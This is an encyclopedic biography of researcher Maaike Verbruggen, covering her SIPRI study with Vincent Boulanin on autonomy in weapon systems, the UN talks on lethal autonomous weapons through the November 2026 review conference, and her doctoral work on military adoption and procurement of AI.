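# Maaike Verbruggen: career and research on military technology

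## Education, internships and the debate on autonomous weapons

Maaike Verbruggen is a Dutch researcher who studies new military technologies, how armed forces adopt them, and the treaties and export rules states use to try to restrain them. Much of her work concerns autonomous weapons, drones and the military use of artificial intelligence. She worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2016 and 2017, then moved to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) to begin a doctorate on military innovation in AI.

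Verbruggen took a BA in history and a BSc in sociology at Radboud University in Nijmegen, and completed an MPhil in peace and conflict studies at the University of Oslo before SIPRI hired her in April 2016. Her training in history still shows in the research questions listed in CSDS's *Maaike Verbruggen*, her profile at the VUB's Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy. They include how military technology has changed the environmental impact of warfare since the Industrial Revolution, and how states keep control of defence innovation when civilian companies lead it. Her interests range from small arms to weapons of mass destruction. ITIF's *Maaike Verbruggen*, an older biography from a Washington technology think tank, adds biotechnology and human enhancement as side subjects.

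Before the SIPRI job, Verbruggen did three internships, listed in SIPRI's *Maaike Verbruggen*. One was at SIPRI, in the Dual-use and Arms Trade Control Programme, which studies the licences and export rules that govern trade in arms and dual-use goods. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can cut parts for cars or missiles. SIPRI is an independent institute founded in 1966 that gathers data on conflict, armaments and arms control from open sources and publishes it for governments, researchers and the press.

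Verbruggen also interned at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that supports disarmament treaties and negotiations. She worked in its Information and Outreach Branch, which handles publications and public education. UNODA officials also help run disarmament conferences. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the acting director of UNODA's Geneva branch served as secretary-general of the meeting that formalized the talks on autonomous weapons.

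She also interned at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in the department for non-proliferation, arms control, disarmament and arms export controls. Such departments prepare the positions that national delegates take to disarmament meetings and advise on which arms sales a government should license. The internship gave her some experience of government work on arms control before she began writing reports for diplomats.

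### How the talks began

The debate that Verbruggen joined in 2016 was about three years old. It takes place within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The treaty is a framework that contains its actual rules in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The laser protocol is a precedent for banning a weapon early. At their December 2016 meeting, the treaty's members noted that nobody had confirmed any use of a blinding laser weapon.

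In 2013 the members, then as now a majority of the world's states, asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running history of the process, lists three meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Each chairperson reported on his or her own responsibility, so the reports did not commit any government to anything.

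Partly because of that limitation, states at the review conference of December 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body open to all members of the treaty, and told it to submit its own report to their annual meeting. They gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 under an Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gill. The first week would go ahead only if the finances were in order by 1 March. Digital Watch lists only one session for that year, in November, so the group appears to have had only half the planned time in its first year.

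The formal group was not yet negotiating a treaty. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the study that SIPRI had hired her to work on, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) noted that the question of formal action on LAWS was not yet officially on the agenda. They reported that 19 states wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using such weapons, as did the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that includes Human Rights Watch. Most other states said they were not ready to discuss a ban because they were still working out what increasing autonomy in weapons would mean.

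That reply reflected a real difficulty. A "pre-emptive" ban assumes that the weapons do not exist yet, and whether they exist depends on how one defines them. Some governments may also have used the reply as a delaying tactic.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most common typology of autonomous weapons, which Boulanin and Verbruggen included in their study, comes from Human Rights Watch. It sorts weapons by what a person does at the moment of attack. "The loop" refers to the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing.

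A weapon with a human *in* the loop applies force only when a person commands it to. For example, a crew on the ground operates the American MQ-9 Reaper drone, watching the video feed, choosing the target and releasing the missile.

With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can choose a target and fire by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, works like this in its automatic mode.

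With a human *out* of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no human input after launch. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering weapon, meaning a munition that flies over an area, searches for a target and crashes into it. Harpy searches for enemy radar signals.

The weapons don't fit neatly under the three labels. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most existing systems able to acquire and engage targets autonomously were defensive and under human supervision, and were meant to fire on their own only when an attack left people too little time to respond. But an attack that fast also leaves a sailor very little time to veto a shot. People do supervise Phalanx, though during an attack they may have only a few seconds to intervene.

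The opposite problem arises with loitering weapons, the only offensive type the two authors knew of in 2017 that could engage targets autonomously. People set the flight time, search area and target category in advance. A Harpy strike therefore involves a good deal of human judgement, but the person exercises it before the attack and cannot see what is next to the radar when the weapon arrives.

The definition of LAWS therefore mattered because it would determine which weapons a ban covered. If the term includes any weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, Phalanx arguably qualifies, and a ban would affect equipment that navies have relied on for decades. A definition limited to machines that operate with no human limits at all may cover nothing that any army would want to buy. Much of the later diplomacy shifted its focus from the machine to human control,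 meaning people's ability to understand, direct and stop a weapon's use of force.

### From guiding principles to a text

The GGE agreed fairly quickly on general statements. In 2017 it concluded that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed guiding principles along the same lines.

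What to do about the weapons was another matter. By 2018 delegations had four options in front of them:

- a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations;
- a political declaration of principles such as human control and accountability;
- more discussion of how people and machines interact and of existing legal duties, which later reports recast as a compilation of existing law and good practice;
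- no new legal measures, on the view that existing law already covers the problem.

Supporters of the first and last options disagree on both legal and moral grounds. Those who want no new law argue that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon is bound by the same rules as one who uses artillery. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accepts that the commander stays responsible. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), she objects that an algorithm should not decide who lives and dies, and that better technology cannot solve this problem. Evidence about how well the weapons perform will therefore not settle the moral disagreement.

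The group works by consensus, which gives every member a veto. In 2021 it failed to agree on any conclusions or recommendations. In 2023 it agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and that nobody should deploy a system that cannot comply with the law. Its next mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding. Under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, delegates worked through successive drafts. The November 2024 draft contained a characterisation of LAWS and a prohibition on using them without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

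In den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. AFP, in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), described the report as a text defining LAWS to which nearly 130 countries had agreed. This is the closest states have come to a shared definition. Not all states accept it, since about a third of the UN's members are outside the CCW and a group's report is not a treaty.

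### The review conference of November 2026

The report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Most of the participating states wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules, though the counts vary. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reposted a Swiss news report that put the number at nearly 100. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had given Newsweek a figure of 130 and estimated that about a dozen states were opposed. The campaign must be counting some states outside the treaty, which has only 128 members. Neither number is directly comparable with the 19 states of 2017, because those had asked for a complete ban and a binding instrument could be much milder.

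Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) described the divide as being between the majority and the countries that have the technology.

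*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that openly favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the last night. A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, the proposal's supporters gave up first the protocol and then the presumption that the result would be binding. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

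Only a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" remained. The expert group will report back in 2028, and the rules it proposes may be binding or optional. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the decision a significant step forward. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome. Both reactions are defensible, because the members had never before agreed to draft an instrument, and any one of them can still stop it from becoming law.

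Some of the pressure may now shift to narrower aims or other venues. On 3 December the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, called for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. States have done so before, negotiating the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions elsewhere. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

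## Research assistant at SIPRI with Vincent Boulanin, 2016 to 2017

At SIPRI, Verbruggen worked mainly on a study of how widely autonomy was already used in the world's weapons. Its author note lists her as a research assistant from April 2016 to November 2017, the month the study came out. Vincent Boulanin, a political scientist who had joined SIPRI in 2014 after a doctorate in Paris, was the principal investigator. At the launch, SIPRI called him the main author and her the co-author. They are jointly credited for the whole report, so a reader cannot tell which passages are hers.

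The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the work. They wanted something that diplomats in the CCW talks could use, and the report includes a glossary and explains at length how computers recognise things.

### The 381 systems

Boulanin and Verbruggen set out to answer four questions: what technology makes autonomy possible, how much of it existing weapons have, what leads armed forces to adopt more of it or keeps them from doing so, and where the innovation happens. They read the civilian and military literature, interviewed experts and surveyed current military research projects in the ten largest arms-producing countries and China. China was listed separately because SIPRI had no reliable sales figures for its arms companies. They also built a dataset of military systems with at least one autonomous function, which had 381 entries by April 2017.

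Of the 381 entries, 175 were weapons, 195 were unarmed, and for 11 it was unclear from the sources whether they were armed. The unarmed machines were included partly for context and partly because an army could arm them later. More than half of the entries were aircraft, and 131 were still in development.

The authors sorted the autonomous functions into five groups. Many systems had functions in several of them.

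| Function | What the machine does by itself | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Navigates, follows a soldier, takes off and lands | 277 |
| Targeting | Carries out some or all steps from finding a target to firing | 154 |
| Intelligence | Detects explosives, intruders or gunfire, or draws maps | 56 |
| Interoperability | Works with other machines or with troops | 55 |
| Health management | Recharges itself or detects its own faults | 42 |

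The 154 systems in the targeting row matter most for the debate on autonomous weapons, but most of them were not known to fire by themselves. In 50, the software only advised a human operator. Another 24 were almost all unarmed machines that passed target information to someone else. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish whether a further 31 could attack on their own. The remaining 49, about 13 per cent of the dataset, could engage a target without a person's direct involvement.

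The 13 per cent is a share of the models Boulanin and Verbruggen catalogued, not of all the world's military robots. They did not try to be comprehensive, and covered systems from twelve countries. Because they counted models, a prototype counts the same as a gun that nineteen navies use. They left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, because mapping those would have required a separate study. They also left out loitering weapons that stay in the air for less than half an hour, such as the American Switchblade.

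Boulanin and Verbruggen worked from open sources, including industry guides, press releases, newspaper articles, company websites and YouTube videos. They looked for three independent sources on each system, but often could not find them, and added a colour code for reliability. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate what their products can do, and armed forces have reason to keep it secret. Autonomy is also mostly software, which does not show in photographs and can be changed with an update. The dataset is therefore good evidence that certain kinds of weapon exist, but rather weak evidence of how common they are or how soldiers set them in the field.

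### One gun, three settings

Some engineers and governments measure autonomy by how much a person is involved, which is the basis of the "loop" labels. Others measure it by how sophisticated the machine's decisions are, and distinguish automatic, automated and autonomous systems. Boulanin and Verbruggen preferred to ask which tasks a machine performs without human input, and to judge each task separately. The word "autonomous" alone doesn't show whether a drone can land itself, which worries few people, or pick its own targets, which worries many.

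The Super aEgis II, a gun turret from the South Korean company DODAAM, shows why this helps. Its cameras and heat sensors can find a person without help, reportedly from three kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. It is much worse at identifying what it has found. It responds to heat and movement and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, though it can reportedly sense explosives under someone's clothes. It can also give spoken challenges and warnings to anyone it detects.

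DODAAM originally designed the gun to carry out every step, including firing, by itself. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company gave it three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. The operator is on the loop in the second mode and out of the loop in the third. According to DODAAM, every customer had chosen the first.

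Whether the Super aEgis II is an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. It qualifies under the broad American definition, which arguably covers Phalanx too, because of its other two modes. The British definition of the time required a machine to understand "higher-level intent", and no mode of this gun comes close to that. Boulanin and Verbruggen could describe the gun without settling the argument by taking its functions one at a time: detection is autonomous, identification is crude, and firing depends on a setting that the owner can change. That setting is a difficulty for arms control, since an inspector who looked at the hardware would learn little about how the owner uses the gun.

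### What the software could recognise

Weapons find targets with automatic target recognition, software that dates from the 1970s and still worked on the same principle in 2017. The software compares sensor data with a stored library of target signatures. A tank's signature is its shape and height, a submarine's is its sound, and a missile's is its speed and often its radio emissions. If the data match a signature, the software reports a target.

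Boulanin and Verbruggen found this technology "rather rudimentary". It worked for large, well-defined military objects against a plain background in good weather, but false detections rose quickly when the weather worsened or the scene became cluttered. It could not pick up new signatures after launch or detect civilians standing next to the target. The only system they knew of that could recognise surrender was the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that did so by detecting raised arms and was already out of service.

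Progress was slow because developers lacked training data, particularly images of people in realistic settings, and armed forces often classified the data that existed. Machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, could improve recognition but behaved unpredictably. Boulanin and Verbruggen cited an experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a lion too slightly for a person to notice, and the software then labelled it a library. They concluded that machine learning in weapons was still at the stage of experimental research and was unlikely to move past it soon. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2017, but drones in Ukraine have since taken machine learning beyond that stage.

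Weapons that fire on their own had nonetheless been around for decades, because targets are easier to recognise in defence, where an incoming missile is fast and heading towards the defender. At least 89 countries had air defence systems with automatic modes, all descended from the American Mark 56, which dates from the Second World War. Tanks carry a smaller version, an active protection system, which shoots at approaching rockets too quickly for a person to approve the shot. A system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, ten metres is enough.

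Human supervision did not always help, even when there was time for it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and already expecting an attack, believed it was a fighter diving towards them. They decided to fire, so a rule requiring a human decision would not have saved the aircraft.

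### The offensive exception

The dataset contained four operational loitering weapons, all Israeli, that could find and attack targets fully autonomously: the Harpy, its successors the Harop and the Harpy NG, and the Orbiter 1K. All but the Harpy could also operate under human control, and their users seemed to reserve full autonomy for attacks on radar stations. Azerbaijan reportedly kept a person in the loop when it used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, hitting six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

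The United States, Britain and Germany had started similar projects and dropped them, partly because of cost and technical problems. Boulanin and Verbruggen also cited controversy over autonomous targeting and the US Air Force's reported reluctance to own a weapon it could not control at all times. This evidence suggests that armed forces sometimes turn down autonomy they could have had.

The headline finding that loitering weapons were the only offensive type with this ability holds for the systems Boulanin and Verbruggen counted, but it is too strong as a statement about all weapons. Their dataset excluded guided munitions. In the report's chapter on those munitions, they describe the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile already in service. Its crew can assign it an area instead of a particular target, and the missile then searches there for armoured vehicles and attacks what it finds.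 Boulanin and Verbruggen remark that it works very much like a loitering weapon in this respect.

### Why armed forces want autonomy, and why they hesitate

The military case for autonomy is largely that a machine reacts faster than a person, doesn't get tired, and can keep working where an enemy has jammed the radio link. Autonomy can also reduce the number of people needed. One drone on a long surveillance mission needed a rotating crew of 30, plus another 80 people to manage and process the data. A US Air Force study estimated that letting one pilot control several drones could cut personnel by half or more.

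Even so, Boulanin and Verbruggen saw no declared arms race. The United States was the only country that had officially made autonomy central to its strategy, and others were watching it. The obstacles they listed were at least as substantial as the attractions:

- Operators who merely supervise a machine lose track of what is going on, and attention can start to slip after half an hour.
- In a survey of US Air Force pilots, a third said they would rather leave the service than fly a drone from the ground.
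- International law restricts attacks that nobody has assessed, and campaigners had made the subject politically awkward.
- Procurement offices set up to buy ships and aircraft over decades are bad at buying software, which may be obsolete by the time the vehicle is ready.

The US Navy had recently given up a programme for a carrier-based combat drone and moved the money to crewed fighters. Prototypes had flown, but the budget was tight and the Navy preferred aircraft it already knew. Much of this chapter concerns how organisations adopt or resist new technology, which is close to the subject Verbruggen chose for her doctorate.

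From this the authors predicted slow, incremental adoption. The one development they named that could speed it up was a drastic change in global security and a major war between modern armed forces. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought such a war, so the faster adoption since then does not refute the forecast. But the prediction of slow adoption held for only about four years.

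### Dropping "full autonomy"

The report ends with eight recommendations to the expert group in Geneva. The first two, which are the most consequential, are that delegates should discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of LAWS as a category, and that they should ask how autonomy changes human control instead of concentrating on full autonomy. Boulanin and Verbruggen argued that no major armed force was trying to remove people entirely, so a debate about fully autonomous weapons would leave out the weapons that armies were buying.

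At the launch, Verbruggen told SIPRI that, given the limits of current technology, people had to remain the ones who receive tactical information and decide on targets. Her argument is practical, unlike the ICRC's moral objection, and it weakens as the technology improves.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had built its case on the category that the study proposed setting aside. The campaign could reply that "autonomy in weapon systems" covers everything from autopilots to the Harpy, which is too wide a range to ban.

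Their reasoning also has a weak step. They wrote that weapons will never be fully autonomous because people will always control them "at some level" and write their programs. By that standard, a landmine is also under human control, because someone chose the weight that sets it off and buried it in a particular field. The main question is whether control at the moment of design or launch is enough, and the slogan against "full" autonomy does not settle it.

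States took half of the advice: they turned to human control but kept the term LAWS.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

One recommendation concerned the legal check that a weapon should pass before anyone uses it. Two further publications covered this check in December 2017, just after Verbruggen had left. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and no international body checks it.

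The reviewers have to consider three rules of the law of war when a weapon helps to choose targets. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians, and from soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to verify the target and to choose the means that spare civilians as far as feasible. The Harpy cannot check for civilians near a radar, so a reviewer could accept it for remote areas and refuse it for a city. Boulanin and Verbruggen reasoned along the same lines.

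Proportionality is the hardest of the three to automate, because military advantage has no unit of measurement. Some lawyers the authors cite, including Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, think a commander could set a conservative limit on civilian harm before launch. The limit would have to stay valid for as long as the weapon was in the air, so it would work better for a ten-minute flight over empty desert than for a nine-hour flight over a town.

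*Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reports on a conference that SIPRI held in September 2017 with the Swedish and Dutch foreign ministries and Canada's defence department. According to SIPRI, 75 experts attended, including officials who carry out Article 36 reviews. They discussed three fields: cyberwarfare, artificial intelligence and robotics, and human enhancement (improving soldiers' abilities with, for instance, drugs or implants). Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that the fields differed greatly in maturity but raised similar problems for reviewers.

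Testing is a large part of the problem with software, for reasons the mapping study had explained. Engineers can try to prove mathematically that a program is correct, but this soon becomes unmanageable for a complex system. The alternative is to test it on a sample of cases and infer how it will behave in the rest. The number of possible cases doubles with each yes-or-no input, so a system with twenty has just over a million. Real sensors have far more than twenty inputs, and other people and machines on the battlefield behave in ways that testers cannot list in advance.

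Systems that learn make this worse. If engineers train the software beforehand and then freeze it, they can at least test the version that soldiers will use. If it goes on learning in the field, it partly reprograms itself, and each change requires a new test. Boulanin and Verbruggen found no reliable method for testing such systems. Legal reviewers also approve a weapon as they examined it, and its behaviour may have changed a few weeks later.

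Militaries sometimes buy systems without a good test. The US Air Force, for example, sent the Predator drone to war although the drone had failed its operational evaluation.

Good testing is also expensive, which gives governments a reason to share methods. SIPRI had reported earlier that fewer than 20 states were known to have a formal review mechanism, while 174 were parties to the protocol. To encourage other states to set one up, the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (2017), also by Boulanin and Verbruggen, described how nine countries review weapons: Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. SIPRI sent the authorities a questionnaire, and the entries explain who conducts the review, how the state interprets its obligation and what methods it uses.

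The questionnaire records what governments are willing to say about themselves and cannot show whether a review has ever stopped a weapon. The compendium is a useful guide for a government that wants to set up a review, but it covers few of the countries that made the difficult weapons. It leaves out Israel, South Korea, Russia and China. Israel made all four autonomous loitering weapons in the mapping study, and Israel and South Korea made all three sentry guns.

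### Later use

Boulanin continued this line of work at SIPRI. On 10 April 2018 he moderated an event in Geneva on legal reviews of autonomous weapons. The participants looked for good practice from both the legal and the technical side, according to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018). SIPRI, which published the mapping study, called it a "landmark" in its *Annual Review 2017* (2018).

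The data is probably the part of the report that other researchers can reuse most. SIPRI planned to put the dataset online, and the report's appendix lists individual systems with their makers, development status and number of users. For example, the Russian AK-630 naval gun had 19 users and the American Patriot missile system had 14. Anyone who repeats the count can compare each weapon with the April 2017 data if they use the same rules about what to leave out.

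## Doctoral research in Brussels on military AI, from 2017

Verbruggen joined the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) on 1 November 2017 as a doctoral researcher at its Institute for European Studies. The Belgian research portal lists her at the institute until 31 January 2021 and at the Brussels School of Governance from the next day, so the change was probably a reorganisation of the university rather than a new job. Her later VUB profile places her in the school's Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy.

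In her thesis, Verbruggen studies what enables and what obstructs military innovation in artificial intelligence. Military innovation is the process by which armed forces develop, buy and adopt new technologies and ways of fighting. Even a program that works well may go unused, for example because an air force's pilots don't trust it. The mapping study had already listed obstacles such as inattentive supervisors and slow procurement offices, and she studied them in their own right for her doctorate. In 2019 and 2020 she published four short pieces on the subject: a five-page journal article, a speech, a six-page book chapter and a magazine article.

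### Does civilian AI pass easily into weapons?

Supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons often both assume that civilian companies will make such weapons much easier to build. Like cars and warehouse robots, these weapons need software that can recognise objects and navigate. Supporters conclude that a ban is urgent because many armies could soon have the parts, while opponents conclude that it would be pointless because no treaty could keep ordinary software out of weapons.

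Verbruggen (2019) questioned the shared assumption in *The Role of Civilian Innovation*, an article in *Global Policy*. She drew on research into technology transfer, the way an invention from one setting comes into use in another.

In a speech at the New Horizons Summit the same year, which the Brussels think tank Beyond the Horizon published, she explained the underlying idea that a technology works only as part of a "regime". A weapon, for example, depends on training, maintenance schedules, habits and the relations between an army and its contractors. Software companies have different habits and follow different rules, so nobody can take a program from one regime and expect it to work in another.

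An army that wants civilian AI has to acquire it from an industry that does business differently from the defence industry. In defence, governments specify what a weapon must do, wait years for it and then change it little over a long service life. They care more about quality than price, and the researchers traditionally don't keep the intellectual property. A civilian software company decides for itself what to make, gives its engineers a good deal of freedom, shares code and keeps changing the product. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a project at Utrecht University that summarised the article, many companies also find that governments spend too little to justify the trouble of their procurement procedures.

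Few people knew both the technology industry and the military. Technology companies employed few veterans, and armed forces had a small but growing presence in Silicon Valley. Engineers therefore had little idea what soldiers needed, and the two sides had built little trust.

Many engineers also refuse military work. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. In the speech, Verbruggen gave several reasons for such resistance. Some engineers had chosen Google because of its old slogan, "don't be evil". The workforce comes from many countries, so appeals to patriotism are less effective. That spring's protests also coincided with anger at President Trump's immigration policy, and many of them targeted work for the immigration enforcement agency. Other engineers feared that someone would later turn their harmless software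 into a weapon. She added that senior managers were usually keener on military work than their staff.

Even when a company is willing to supply an army, the army still has much to do. Verbruggen wrote that nobody can take a finished program, rename a few variables and "add a machine gun to it". A pedestrian detector trained on photographs of city streets has had no training on soldiers under camouflage nets, and pedestrians don't usually try to fool it. Armed forces have plenty of data, but they often have not labelled it, and civilian contractors without security clearance may not see it. Some functions, such as coordinating a swarm or running a war game, interest mostly armed forces, so someone has to develop them specially.

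She concluded that civilian innovation increases what is technically possible but does not automatically bring major advances in LAWS or spread them quickly.

In the speech, Verbruggen warned against the story that companies do everything and governments nothing, since many key components of the iPhone have their roots in defence research. She also said that the obstacles to transfer grow as a technology gets closer to a finished product. An army can borrow a principle from basic research more easily than it can put an off-the-shelf program into a missile. She considered none of the obstacles fundamental and expected transfer to increase slowly as relations between the sectors improved.

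### Why she thought governance was possible

Verbruggen concluded that "effective governance is thus within reach". Her reasoning seems to be that if weapons don't follow automatically from civilian progress, people still decide whether to build them. A ministry has to sign a contract, release data and pay for the adaptation, and governments can set conditions at those points without regulating civilian products such as phone cameras. This is a decent answer to the claim that control is impossible, but it is less useful to campaigners who rely on urgency, because slow diffusion also gives states more time.

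This reasoning has a gap, because obstacles to building a weapon do not make it easier for states to agree on limits. The governments that resisted binding rules in Geneva did not act because engineers disliked the Pentagon. Armies will also spend money to remove such obstacles.

The article is short and mostly theoretical, and most of the research on the subject concerned the United States. Verbruggen acknowledged that other countries differ. China has no sharp line between public and private companies. In Israel, 90 per cent of technology workers are veterans because of conscription, so companies understand what the army needs and cooperation is fairly easy.

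These exceptions matter because Israel made the Harpy and the other fully autonomous loitering weapons in the mapping study. The Harpy is older than the present boom in civilian AI, so this does not prove that close ties between companies and the army produced it. But if the countries furthest ahead with such weapons have the least friction, Silicon Valley is a poor guide to how fast these weapons will spread.

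Her point about adaptation also depends on armed forces insisting on military standards. An army at war may accept cheap drones that use commercial parts and often fail, if it can tolerate losing many of them.

### New companies and a refusal, 2025 and 2026

Investors have since put a lot of money into companies that avoid some of these obstacles. Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026) put defence technology's share of European venture capital at 11.1 per cent. Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones, raised $1.8 billion in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*). According to Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie*, it develops weapons with private money before any government has ordered them. This reverses the process Verbruggen described. Twenty-four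 governments also created the NATO Innovation Fund to invest directly in defence start-ups (German Marshall Fund, 2026). Companies like Helsing set out to work for armed forces and can hire people who want to do so. Their growth supports Verbruggen's claim that armies need specially developed products. It also makes her expectation of a slow transition look doubtful, though investment figures do not show how many weapons are in service.

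The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, began when the company's management refused to accept new contract terms. Anthropic accepted national security work, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before his deadline. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The appeals court upheld the exclusion by two to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit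 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant one.

The case supports Verbruggen's point that some people in the technology industry resist military uses, but she had expected employees to resist and managers to be more willing. Claude was also already part of the department's information systems, so a general-purpose civilian model was in military use, though the ruling does not show that it had gone into weapons. Refusal has also had serious consequences. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, reluctance in the industry will probably slow armed forces down less than seemed likely in 2019.

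### Buying AI before it works

In May 2020 Verbruggen, who was also concerned about slow adoption, warned armed forces against buying AI that was not ready. In *AI & Military Procurement* (Verbruggen, 2020), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, she urged procurement officers to learn what the technology did well and badly.

Verbruggen borrowed a rough ranking of tasks by how well AI did them from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. AI did best at narrow tasks with a clear right answer, such as recognising images or translating. It did worse at judgements on which people disagree, such as whether a post is hate speech. It was worst at predicting what people will do, where Narayanan thought it did little better than linear regression, a simple, old statistical method. She also cited a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who found that software for predicting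 whether offenders would reoffend did no better than people without expertise in criminal justice.

Verbruggen worried most about products that only seem to work. An army can easily see whether a tank drives, but it is much harder to tell whether a program has correctly picked the recruits who will make good special forces soldiers. The US military was then trying to use AI to do this for the Marine Corps. Such a program may be measuring the wrong thing. One civilian recruitment tool had identified the name Jared and a history of playing lacrosse as key signs of job performance. Verbruggen thought they were probably stand-ins for gender and social class.

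Soldiers who trust a faulty program may also stop paying attention. The European Union was developing lie detectors for border control, based on the idea that people everywhere express six basic emotions in the same way. The largest review of the research had found that expressions vary between cultures, people and situations. A border guard who trusted such a detector could let a real threat through.

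Soldiers may also change their behaviour to get better scores from the software. A US training system tracked their eye movements, hand movements and voices to find individual weaknesses. Soldiers are likely to react by adapting to the measure without getting better at what it is supposed to measure, which computer scientists call strategic classification. People do the same when they open several credit lines to raise a credit score. A soldier who learns to score well in this way may fight worse, or take less care to obey the law.

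Verbruggen expected armed forces to feel pressure to buy such products anyway. The media exaggerated what AI could do, and governments feared falling behind their rivals. Some companies promised a product long before they could make it, or sold "autonomous" machines that people were secretly operating.

She advised starting with a problem and only then asking whether AI would solve it. She thought detecting mines and translating unfamiliar languages in the field were promising uses. She also wanted armed forces to recruit and reward people who understood the technology, since those they already had were often isolated and saw their careers stall. She thought money should go into new ways of testing autonomous systems, a subject she later covered at more length.

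Parts of the article are now dated. Its example of text generation was GPT-2, a model from 2019. Verbruggen also cited surveys to show that the public expected too much too soon. In one from 2018, people around the world gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2039, while machine learning experts gave the same odds only by 2061. In late 2026, the public's date looks like the better guess. Her warnings about poor measures have held up better. They apply however capable the software is, because even a stronger model can't find information that was never recorded in a recruit's file.

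### AI and nuclear risk

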